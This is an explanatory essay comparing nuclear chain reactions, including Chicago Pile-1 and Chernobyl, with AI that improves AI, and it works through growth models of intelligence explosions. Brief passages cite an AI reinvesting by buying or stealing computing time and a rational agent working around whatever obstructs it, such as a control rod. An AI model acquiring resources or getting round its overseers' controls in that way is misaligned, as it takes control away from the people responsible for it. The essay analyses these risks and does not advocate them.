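# Self-improvement that raises its own multiplication factor: how it differs from a fission chain reaction, and what that changes about warning signs

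## Nuclear chain reactions and the comparison with AI that improves AI

In a nuclear chain reaction, an atomic nucleus splits and releases neutrons that go on to split others. Writers on artificial intelligence often compare this to AI systems that help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. In a reactor of fixed shape and materials, each generation of neutrons is the same multiple of the last, however many neutrons there are, so growth is exponential. But AI research can produce systems that are better at AI research, so the multiple itself can rise as output accumulates, and growth can then be faster than exponential.

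### The multiplication factor and the generation time

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron it can split, and each split releases 2.4 neutrons on average. Some of these leak out through the surface, others are absorbed by graphite, steel or impurities, and the rest split more uranium. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, or equivalently the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. An assembly is critical when k is 1, subcritical below 1 and supercritical above 1. Nave points out in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* that k for uranium-235 cannot exceed 2.4, since a fission cannot cause more fissions than the number of neutrons it releases. Power reactors run with k barely above 1.

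The other number that matters is the generation time, the average time between a neutron's release in one fission and the next fission it causes. Call it T. If N(n) is the number of neutrons in generation n, then

N(n+1) = kN(n), and so N(n) = k^n × N(0).

After a time t, t/T generations have passed and the population is N(0) × k^(t/T). This is an exponential in t with a growth rate of (ln k)/T. For k close to 1, ln k is almost exactly k − 1, so the rate is about (k − 1)/T and the doubling time is about 0.693 × T/(k − 1). In Nave's example, k is 1.001, so the population doubles in 693 generations, or 0.693 seconds if each generation lasts a thousandth of a second.

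The growth rate does not depend on N. As long as k and T are unchanged, the number of free neutrons in a pile doubles in the same time whether it starts at a thousand or a billion.

### Chicago Pile-1

In October and November 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first assembly to pass the critical point, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. They called it a pile because they stacked it by hand, in layers, from about 385 tons of graphite bricks and 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide. Each added layer raised k, because a neutron then had more uranium to hit before it escaped.

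Fermi knew where the critical point lay before he reached it. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and in a subcritical pile each starts a chain that dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons in all. That total climbs steeply as k nears 1. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the declassified report on the pile, lists the counts from indium foil near the center: 470 a minute at layer 36, 1,940 at layer 47 and 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count, a quantity that must fall to zero at the critical point. The curve reached zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th.

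On December 2 they drew out the last of the cadmium strips, which had been holding k down by absorbing neutrons, and k rose to about 1.0006. In an eyewitness account, Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, Fermi closes his slide rule and announces that the curve is exponential. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), gives a doubling time of two minutes and a run of 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold.

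The two-minute doubling time is a little uncertain. Fermi reported that the intensity rose by "approximately" a factor of 2 every minute with the cadmium fully out, but a few lines later he put the "relaxation time" under the same conditions at about two minutes. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, takes relaxation time to mean doubling time, which may be where the usual figure comes from. Physicists more often use the term for the time it takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. If Fermi used it that way, the intensity doubled in about 83 seconds, and his two figures roughly agree.

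Whichever figure is right, the rise was very slow for a process whose individual steps take a small fraction of a second, because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. Most neutrons are released at the moment of fission and are called prompt neutrons. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from the fragments of the split nucleus as they decay seconds or minutes later. Smyth reprints a measurement of them that Snell, Nedzel and Ibser reported in May 1942. They exposed 106 pounds of uranium oxide to neutrons from a cyclotron, switched the cyclotron off, and filmed a counter as it detected the delayed neutrons. These fell into four groups with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds and made up about 1 percent of all fission neutrons. A later reactor-training text, *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, puts the share at 0.65 percent for uranium-235 and 0.21 percent for plutonium-239.

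Yudkowsky illustrates this effect in the Chicago pile by taking 0.6 percent of the neutrons to be delayed. Without them, the multiplication factor would have been 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, instead of 1.0006, so the pile was subcritical on prompt neutrons alone. Each burst of prompt fissions died away. The reaction grew only because delayed neutrons started new bursts, and it could grow no faster than those neutrons arrived.

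If prompt neutrons alone had given the pile a k of 1.0006, its neutron population would have doubled every tenth of a second, by Yudkowsky's figure. Doubling at that k takes about 1,155 generations, so his figure implies a generation time just under a ten-thousandth of a second. With Nave's rounder value of a thousandth of a second, doubling would take a little over one second. If 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive 14 seconds late, the average delay Nave uses, the mean generation time rises to about 0.09 seconds and the doubling time to about 105 seconds, close to what the instruments in Chicago recorded.

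That gap decided whether people could control the pile. Its safety rods took about two seconds to drop in. Power that doubles every tenth of a second doubles twenty times in two seconds, a millionfold rise, while power that doubles every minute or two barely changes. Fermi found the pile so easy to control that operators seldom used the automatic regulator. With one of the control strips one centimeter from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Operators held the power level by occasionally moving a rod a centimeter or two, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

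Delayed neutrons keep growth slow only while k stays below roughly 1.0065 in uranium-235. Above that, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own. The pile is then prompt critical, and the doubling time drops sharply. Growth is exponential both below and above this threshold as long as k stays constant. Delayed neutrons only slow it by lengthening the generation time.

The multiplication factor, k, stayed constant during the Chicago run. By the end, the pile was producing about half a watt and had 16,000 times as many neutrons, but the stack of bricks and its k were unchanged. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a retelling on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about AI risk, considers what would have happened if some unforeseen effect had grown with the reaction rate and pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could reinsert the cadmium. In some reactors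 k does change with power, but at half a watt no such effect altered the exponential growth in Fermi's pile.

### Machines that design machines

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term in this broad sense, which covers everything from humans doing nearly all the work to humans doing none, and includes cases where the gains soon dwindle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process feeds on its own output, so no program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a research arrangement spread across people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing hardware. The process is defined by improvements in one cycle adding to the capacity for further improvement. By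 that paper's standard, a laboratory whose engineers hand more and more of their coding to AI has not shown by this alone that such a process is happening, let alone that k is above 1.

In AI research, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. The generation time is the time between the two, such as the months a company takes to use one model to design, train and release the next. The analogy is loose, particularly because a later AI model may well be better at research than an earlier one, while a neutron of the thousandth generation is no better at splitting uranium than one of the first.

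Turing (1950) made the comparison before AI was a field, in answer to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. He likened an idea put into a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. If the pile is below critical size, the disturbance dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are subcritical and return on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a small proportion are supercritical and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him definitely subcritical. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" He did not claim to have shown that one could, and called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief". In his analogy, ideas produce more ideas within a single mind, and the mind stays the same size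 throughout.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that this loop would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". The passage gives no multiplication factor, but his conclusion depends on one. If each machine can improve on itself only a fraction as much as its predecessor did, the improvements can continue forever and still add up to very little. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. This corresponds to a multiplication factor, k, of at least 1 in a fission chain reaction.

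Yudkowsky used the nuclear terms explicitly. He told the story of Chicago Pile-1, then set out three positions on what AI gains by working to improve AI.

If k is below 1, the result is what he called the intelligence fizzle. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each further step in performance, so work of amount w might return only log(w). Reinvesting that return hardly helps. If w is a million, its natural logarithm is about 13.8, and adding 13.8 to w leaves the logarithm almost unchanged. In this world, engineers could build a machine as able as John von Neumann and find it not worth the money, because the easy discoveries are gone and a million such machines would achieve only logarithmically more than one.

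If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion." The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI would gradually add to this process, starting as a small part of the total, and raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky loosely attributed this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. Such growth would be severely disruptive, but it would leave people some time to react.

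The intelligence explosion needs a prompt k far above 1. Here "prompt" means that the AI can reinvest quickly, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. The argument is that humans never had this option. They reinvested the gains from farming and science in many things, but not in larger brains or faster neurons.

Yudkowsky granted that these positions reduce several independent dimensions to one. The nuclear labels sort the cases by the size of k, but the arguments behind them are partly about how k changes. In the fizzle, each round of reinvestment returns a smaller share than the round before, so k falls. In the explosion, the machine becomes better at improving itself, so k can rise. No fixed k, however large, reproduces that change. A bomb, with a k that Yudkowsky puts at around 2.3, grows exponentially just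 as Fermi's pile did, only with a vastly shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky said in a footnote that he chose the pile only as a simple process to start from and that "no argument by analogy is intended." He also pointed out that uranium bricks do not try to push a cadmium rod back out, or rearrange themselves so that it absorbs fewer neutrons, whereas a rational agent looks for ways around whatever obstructs it. For that reason he thought the growth of self-improving AI was closer to economics than to physics. The lesson he took from Chicago was that Fermi could predict which movement of the rod would start the climb because he understood neutrons and uranium. Fermi could not have made that forecast just by extrapolating from the intensity graph. Yudkowsky saw nothing comparable to Fermi's understanding in the study of machine intelligence.

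The comparison with AI concerns a single pile, which does little as material accumulates and then, past the critical point, reacts much faster than the people who assembled it were working. People who half remember the comparison tend to attach it to the leap in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent, and that by 1960 the ratio was 5 million. Grace also checked whether chain reactions could explain this leap and found that they could not, since older explosives relied on chemical chain reactions too. The leap came from moving to a source of energy on a different natural scale with nothing in between, and she saw no obvious counterpart to that in AI. The suddenness of the atomic bomb is therefore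 no evidence that AI will arrive suddenly.

Writers on AI still use the vocabulary of criticality, some more carefully than others. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, explains AI criticality as the moment when a model can train a stronger successor without humans and that successor can do the same, after which the process "does not stop". But a supercritical process may not stay supercritical. Fermi's pile stopped within moments of the rods going in. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) allows for this. It defines a reproduction number for AI research as the strength of the feedback from better AI to further progress, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains amplify from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Both halves of the ratio can depend on how capable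 the AI already is, so progress itself can push the number across 1 and later back again.

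## What keeps the multiplication factor fixed, and what can change it

Fermi's pile kept the same k while its neutron population rose 16,000-fold, because neutrons in a reactor almost never collide with each other. Reuss (2005) puts their density in a working pressurized water reactor at about a hundred million per cubic centimeter, compared with about 10^22 atomic nuclei. Aalto University's *Deterministic transport theory* (2019) gives a neutron density a hundred times higher, which still leaves a trillion nuclei for every neutron. A neutron's chance of splitting a nucleus therefore depends on the nuclei around it and not on the number of other neutrons.

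Garland's *Reactor Physics*, a course text from McMaster University, expresses k as a fraction. The numerator is the number of fission neutrons that the material yields for each neutron it absorbs. The denominator is 1 plus a leakage term, which is larger for a small assembly and for one where neutrons travel far before something absorbs them. Neither part depends on the number of neutrons present. So k is fixed as long as the materials and the geometry stay the same, and the reaction itself does not alter them.

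With k fixed, the neutron population n follows

dn/dt = ((k − 1)/T) × n,

where T is the generation time. This equation is linear in n, which is why the doubling time is the same for any population: ten times as many neutrons at the start means ten times as many at every later moment. Brigham Young University's *Lecture 19 notes* work through a case with k = 1.001 and a generation time of 0.00021 seconds, ignoring delayed neutrons. The population grows 117-fold in the first second and 117-fold again in every second after that.

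A single measurement of the doubling time is therefore enough to predict the whole future power curve, as long as k stays constant. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* gives the power after a time t as the starting power times 2^(t/DT), where DT is the doubling time. If Fermi had let his pile keep running from half a watt, doubling every two minutes, it would have reached a megawatt after 21 more doublings, or 42 minutes. That assumes k stayed the same throughout, which is doubtful for a brick pile producing that much heat.

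The doubling time also has to be measured after the population has settled into steady growth. Just after a change in k, the population is a sum of seven exponentials, as Garland shows, and when k is above 1 only one of them grows. While the other six die away, the population makes a quick step called the prompt jump. Raising k from 1 to about 1.001 lifts the population by about 18 percent in a fraction of a second. After that it climbs by only about 1.2 percent a second, by Brigham Young University's figures. A doubling time taken from the first moments of the jump would be several hundred times too short.

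### Changing k from outside

Operators change k all the time. They can change little about the dimensions of a working reactor, but they can move control rods and, more slowly, change the amount of neutron absorber dissolved in the cooling water. In Chicago, by Yudkowsky's account, Fermi had the last rod pulled out six inches at a time, and the neutron level rose and settled after each pull until one pull took the pile past the critical point.

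Physicists usually describe changes in k using reactivity, (k − 1)/k, which nearly equals k − 1 when k is close to 1. Garland distinguishes reactivity that someone imposes, for example by moving a rod, from reactivity that responds to the reactor's own temperature, power or fuel use. Imposed reactivity depends only on time, but feedback makes the total reactivity depend on n as well.

Suppose an operator withdraws a rod so that the growth rate rises steadily from zero. Write the rate at time t as 2ct, where c is a constant. Then

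dn/dt = 2ct × n, and so n(t) = n(0) × e^(ct²).

This is super-exponential growth, meaning that the proportional growth rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. But the doublings do not shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, so n is finite at any date. If the first doubling takes one minute, the fourth ends at two minutes and the hundredth at ten.

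Something close to this happens in a real reactor above prompt critical. *Dynamics of Ramp-Initiated Reactor Transients* (Kußmaul, 1994) shows that the growth rate there is roughly the reactivity above prompt critical divided by the prompt-neutron generation time, so a steady rise in reactivity steadily raises the growth rate. The relation is much less even around prompt critical. In a fast reactor, where a generation can last about a millionth of a second, the growth rate increases by a factor of 100 to 1,000 as reactivity goes from 0.9 to 1.1 times the delayed-neutron share.

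A real rod also reaches the end of its travel. Growth then becomes exponential again, at whatever rate it had reached.

Even while the rod is moving, the equation remains linear in n. If the operator starts with ten times as many neutrons and moves the rod the same way, there are ten times as many at every later moment, and the doublings come at the same times. The operator's movements determine how the curve bends upward, so anyone who knows the planned movements can calculate the curve in advance.

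### When the reaction's own heat raises k

When a reactor produces substantial power, its fuel and coolant heat up. This changes how readily they absorb neutrons and how many neutrons escape, so the multiplication factor k depends on the reactor's power output. Kußmaul writes that designers have to make the fastest part of this feedback negative, because if it were positive it could lead to "autocatalytic excursions", in which a rise in power causes a further rise.

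A simple model shows how such an excursion would go. Leave out delayed neutrons, and start the reactor exactly at prompt critical with power n0. Let n be the power from now on, and let E be the energy released since the start, so that n = dE/dt. Suppose that none of the heat escapes and that reactivity above prompt critical rises in proportion to E, as aE, where a is the strength of the feedback. With L as the generation time of the prompt neutrons,

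dn/dt = (aE/L) × n = (a/L) × E × dE/dt.

The right-hand side is the rate of change of (a/2L)E². Integrating from the start, when E is zero and the power is n0, gives n = n0 + (a/2L)E². Since n is dE/dt, this is an equation for E alone:

dE/dt = n0 + (a/2L)E².

Its solution is

E(t) = √(2L·n0/a) × tan(t × √(a·n0/2L)).

The tangent goes to infinity when its argument reaches π/2, which happens at

t* = (π/2) × √(2L/(a·n0)).

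Energy and power both become infinite at t*. A time when a growth model reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity, and the model must stop describing reality before then. Kußmaul solves similar equations for a feedback that lowers reactivity. In that case, an outside change, such as a moving rod, must first push the reactor past prompt critical. Power then rises until the heat has cancelled the excess reactivity, and then falls.

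This example uses illustrative values from Kußmaul's report but reverses the sign of the feedback. The reactor starts at a fifth of full power, and each second at full power would add 0.4 of the delayed-neutron share to its reactivity. If that share is 0.34 percent, t* is about 1.3 seconds when L is a ten-thousandth of a second and about 0.13 seconds when L is a millionth of a second.

The table compares the three kinds of growth, scaled so that the first doubling of the neutron population takes one minute in each. The entries are the minutes from the start to the end of each doubling.

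| Doublings completed | k fixed | Growth rate raised steadily by a rod | k raised by the reaction's heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | just under 2 |

With heat feedback, the first doubling takes exactly half of the time to the singularity, and all later doublings happen in the remaining half.

The starting level now matters too. Because t* is proportional to 1/√n0, a reactor that starts with four times the power reaches the singularity in half the time. The starting level has no such effect when k is fixed or when only a rod is changing it, so this gives a precise test for feedback. If a larger initial output would shorten the later doublings, output is changing k.

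Early on, the heated reactor is hard to tell from one with a moving rod. While power is still close to n0, heat builds up at a nearly constant pace, so reactivity rises as if someone were drawing out a rod at constant speed. If a rod in a second reactor raises reactivity at exactly that initial pace, the second reactor's power has grown by a factor of 1.85 when the heated reactor's has doubled. At 98 percent of t*, the heated reactor's power has grown 1,024-fold and the second reactor's about 11-fold. Garland describes a method for calculating reactivity at each moment from the record of the neutron population, which would show k rising in both reactors but would not show the cause.

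No real reactor can release infinite energy. Kußmaul notes that in the most severe excursions the fuel melts and may vaporize, and the resulting pressure can be destructive. The feedback can also run out. If k rises because water is turning to steam, that effect stops raising k when no water is left.

### Chernobyl

The fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station had a feedback of this kind when it exploded on April 26, 1986. It was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and boiling water removes the heat. Since the graphite does the slowing, the water mainly absorbs neutrons, and when some of it turns to steam, more neutrons are left to split uranium. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and they call the change in reactivity for a given change in steam content the void coefficient.

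*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a safety advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, revises the group's 1986 account and reprints the findings of a Soviet state commission. The reactor's design documents gave the void coefficient as negative, but studies after the accident found that it was negative only with fresh fuel. Once the core had settled into routine refueling, losing all the coolant would have raised the reactivity by four to five times the delayed-neutron share, far more than enough to make a critical reactor prompt critical.

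In normal operation, other effects outweighed that of the steam, so a rise in power still lowered reactivity overall. This balance depended on how many control rods were in the core. Pulling rods out raised k directly and also strengthened the reactor's internal feedback by making the void coefficient more positive. By the time of the accident, the overall effect of power on reactivity had become positive.

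The operators were preparing to test whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They meant to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but at 00:28 the power fell unexpectedly to about 30 megawatts. Xenon, a neutron absorber that forms after fission, was also building up in the core. The operators withdrew more control rods to raise the power, and by about 01:00 they had steadied it at 200 megawatts. The water entering the core was by then only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

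The most important number was the operating reactivity margin, which expresses how much absorption remained in the core as an equivalent number of control rods. The rules required an immediate shutdown if it fell to 15 rods. Calculations after the accident put it at 8 shortly before the test began. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements. The advisory group thinks the operator probably did not know the value during the critical part of the test. The staff knew that the margin helped them keep power evenly spread through the core, but not that a low margin made the steam feedback stronger.

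They also could not see how power was distributed from top to bottom. At such low power they depended on detectors outside the core, all level with its middle. By then the upper and lower halves were running almost as two separate reactors.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight main pumps began to slow down, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. The commission found that power did not rise during this time and that no reading required the staff to step in. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

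Three seconds later, alarms registered that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts. If power was at 200 megawatts when the operator pressed the button, it had doubled about every two seconds on average. The shutdown rods needed 18 seconds to insert fully. At 01:23:49, nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, a signal showed rising pressure in the space around the core, meaning at least one fuel channel had burst.

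The rods had set off the rise, or at least made it much worse. Each had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, a column of water sat under the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity in the lower part of the core went up. More power made more steam, which raised reactivity again. In the commission's reconstruction, the runaway began in part of the core and then spread through the rest.

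The excursion ended when it wrecked the reactor. Overheated fuel broke up and burst the channels that held it. The pressure shifted the structure above the core, which jammed the control rods about halfway down. The burst channels also let more water turn to steam, so at first the damage added reactivity. The plant could cope with two channels bursting at once, but pressure from more could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear the remaining channels apart.

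The rods and the steam were both raising k, so it is uncertain how closely this followed the equation for E. The advisory group thinks that steam formed as the pumps slowed probably added some reactivity and that the rods were probably decisive, but says it is "not known for certain" what started the excursion. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, rejected any role for the pumps. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic regulator had easily handled their effect and that power had not risen. The commission's reading of the records supports his claim that power had not risen.

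Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, put less weight on positive feedback. They blame the core's instability on its large size and on power feedback that was too weak to steady it. In their simplified models, the reactivity the rods added was enough by itself to send a destructive shock wave through the water in the fuel channels. If they are right, much of the damage came from a change in k imposed from outside. Even on that account, the power record up to 01:23:40 showed no sign of the coming accident.

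One of the calculations the commission relied on also shows how hard the excursion would have been to forecast. Varying the initial power density within a range of 20 percent changed the total power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level, and the number of fuel assemblies heated to the point of failure from 5 to 40.

Engineers had known about the reactor design's dangerous properties for years. A 1980 study by a Soviet reactor-design institute listed the positive effect of steam on reactivity and noted that a low margin made that effect stronger. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the rods could raise reactivity, but nobody changed the rods. The commission concluded that from about 00:30 on the night of the accident, it was probably already impossible to use the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies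 to confirm this. If so, the reactor was in that state for most of an hour, and its power level did not show it.

So fission can produce either kind of growth. The important distinction is whether output changes the multiplication factor, and AI research could in principle fall on either side. If a laboratory speeds up only because it hires more researchers and buys more chips on a schedule set in advance, its k rises as a reactor's does when an operator withdraws a control rod. If it speeds up because the AI systems it has already built make its research more productive, its own output is raising k, as steam did at Chernobyl.

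## How growth changes when output raises the multiplication factor

Most models of AI that improves AI use a simpler equation than the one for the heated reactor. Let A be the quantity that grows, usually the efficiency of AI systems or their capability at research. The pace of improvement is a power of the A already reached:

dA/dt = cA^p.

Here the constant c sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(p−1). When p is 1, A drops out and the rate is constant, as in a pile with a fixed k. When p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises. When p is above 1, the rate rises with A, so each gain makes later gains come faster.

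### The hyperbolic solution

Suppose p is above 1, and let g0 be the growth rate at the start, when A equals A0. Then g0 = cA0^(p−1). Dividing the equation by A^p and integrating from time zero gives

A0^(−(p−1)) − A^(−(p−1)) = (p−1)ct.

Multiplying through by A0^(p−1) turns the right-hand side into (p−1)g0·t, and solving for A gives

A(t) = A0 × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)), with t* = 1/((p−1)g0).

As t approaches t*, the bracket goes to zero and A goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth. When p is 2, the curve is A0/(1 − t/t*), an ordinary hyperbola.

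The date of the singularity, t*, depends only on p and the starting growth rate. If A starts out growing at 5 percent a month and p is 1.2, t* is 1/(0.2 × 0.05), or 100 months. If p is 1.01, t* is 2,000 months, about 167 years. When p is this close to 1, growth is almost exponential in the early years. After five years A has risen 21-fold, compared with 20-fold for an exponential with the same starting rate.

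By the same formula, A reaches 2^n times its starting value when 1 − t/t* equals 2^(−n(p−1)). Each doubling therefore multiplies the time remaining before t* by 2^(−(p−1)), and each takes 2^(−(p−1)) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.5 for p = 2 and 0.87 for p = 1.2. Because the doublings shorten by a constant factor, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, which equals the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2^(−(p−1)).

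The table shows three curves that each take 12 months to double for the first time. The entries are multiples of the starting value.

| Month | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 4.5 | infinite |
| 36 | 8 | 11.7 | |
| 60 | 32 | 183 | |
| 84 | 128 | about 137,000 | |
| 93 | 215 | infinite | |

With p = 2, every doubling after the first happens in the second year. With p = 1.2, the curve is only 12 percent above the exponential at month 24, but it is nearly six times as high at month 60 and goes to infinity near month 93. Its sixth doubling takes six months and its eleventh takes three.

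The curves that eventually grow faster start out slower, because all three are set to double in exactly 12 months. The exponential grows at a constant 5.8 percent a month, while the p = 1.2 curve starts at 5.4 percent and the p = 2 curve at 4.2 percent. If all three started at 5.8 percent instead, the p = 1.2 curve would reach its singularity at about 87 months and the p = 2 curve at about 17. Comparisons of this kind always depend on where the curves are made to match.

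### How much of the curve to believe

Some growth theorists have ruled out p above 1 on principle. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) describes a paper in which a model of knowledge is acceptable only if knowledge is finite at every date and falls to zero only in the infinitely distant past. Only exponential growth, where p equals 1, meets both conditions, because knowledge becomes infinite at some future date if p is above 1 and started from zero at some past date if p is below 1. Sandberg replies that nobody has reason to expect such a simplified model to hold for all time, and that a model with a singularity can fit current growth well even though it must fail later.

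Human population may be an example. In a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Together these effects make dA/dt proportional to A squared, where A is the population. Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, as p = 2 implies. In the 1970s, growth fell below this hyperbolic trend.

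The practical question is how far A can rise before something stops it. Suppose the limit is a thousand times the starting level. In the example above, the p = 1.2 curve reaches that limit in month 69 and the exponential in month 120, so the higher p saves more than four years even though nothing becomes infinite. The p = 2 curve reaches it less than a day before its singularity, and a real process would very likely have stopped following the equation by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out more generally that a hyperbola may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability.

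The infinity also depends partly on the choice of a power law. The time A needs to climb from A0 to infinity is the integral of dA divided by the pace of improvement, which adds up the time each small gain takes. For a power law, this total is finite whenever p is above 1, so all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But if the pace is cA × ln A, the total is infinite and the singularity never comes, even though the growth rate, c × ln A, rises forever. Instead, A squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that this could happen if each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of other researchers, because they benefit weakly from one another's work. In equations like these, only a narrow range of formulas gives growth between exponential and hyperbolic,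 though delays in the feedback widen that range a great deal.

### Solomonoff's model

In 1985, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, credited this progress to the world's computer scientists. He reasoned that if machines that could do their work doubled the size of the community, the doubling time would fall from four years to two.

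Let S be the size of the community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, with both equal to 1 at the start. Solomonoff wrote

dS/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = bS.

R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. An R of 1 means that one year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community. The constant b is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if S stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

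dS/dt = b(S² − 1)/2 + R.

This has the same form as the equation for the energy released in the heated reactor, a constant plus a multiple of the square. Once S is large, the squared term is much larger than the constant, so p is 2.

Solomonoff calculated that S becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. (The equation as printed gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.) Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because the growing community makes computing cheaper, which offsets much of the lower spending.

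Solomonoff estimated that hardware equal to one human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985. A machine community as large as the human one, which he put at ten thousand, would therefore have cost $100 billion. Forty years of ordinary progress would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make R 0.1, and his equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over those years. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the weakest assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

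*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simpler version of the model that is not in Solomonoff's paper. In it, digital researchers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. These doubling times are exactly those of dA/dt = cA² with a first doubling of two years.

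### Where the exponent comes from

In both versions, each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research as the last. In practice, later doublings usually take more research, which makes p less than 2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows the effect with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half while the number of researchers doubles, each doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. If the number of papers needed instead triples each time, from 2 to 6 to 18, the doublings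 take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows down. The growth exponent p is about 1.42 in the accelerating case and 0.42 in the slowing one. Growth is exponential if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

Economists use a more general equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology as a whole:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers who work at the same time duplicating one another's efforts and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as the easier improvements run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the proportional growth rate the same researchers achieve by 29 percent.

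With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever research gets harder, so growth in A slows. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by adding that the number of researchers had grown exponentially. In the equation, this keeps A growing at a constant rate, equal to λ/β times the growth rate of L. This resembles a reactor whose operator keeps withdrawing a control rod to compensate for used fuel.

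AI changes the equation by making L depend on A. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts: better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. Suppose that AI does all of the research, and let A be its computational efficiency. The number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is then its stock of computing power, C, times A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

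dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β), and so p = 1 + λ − β.

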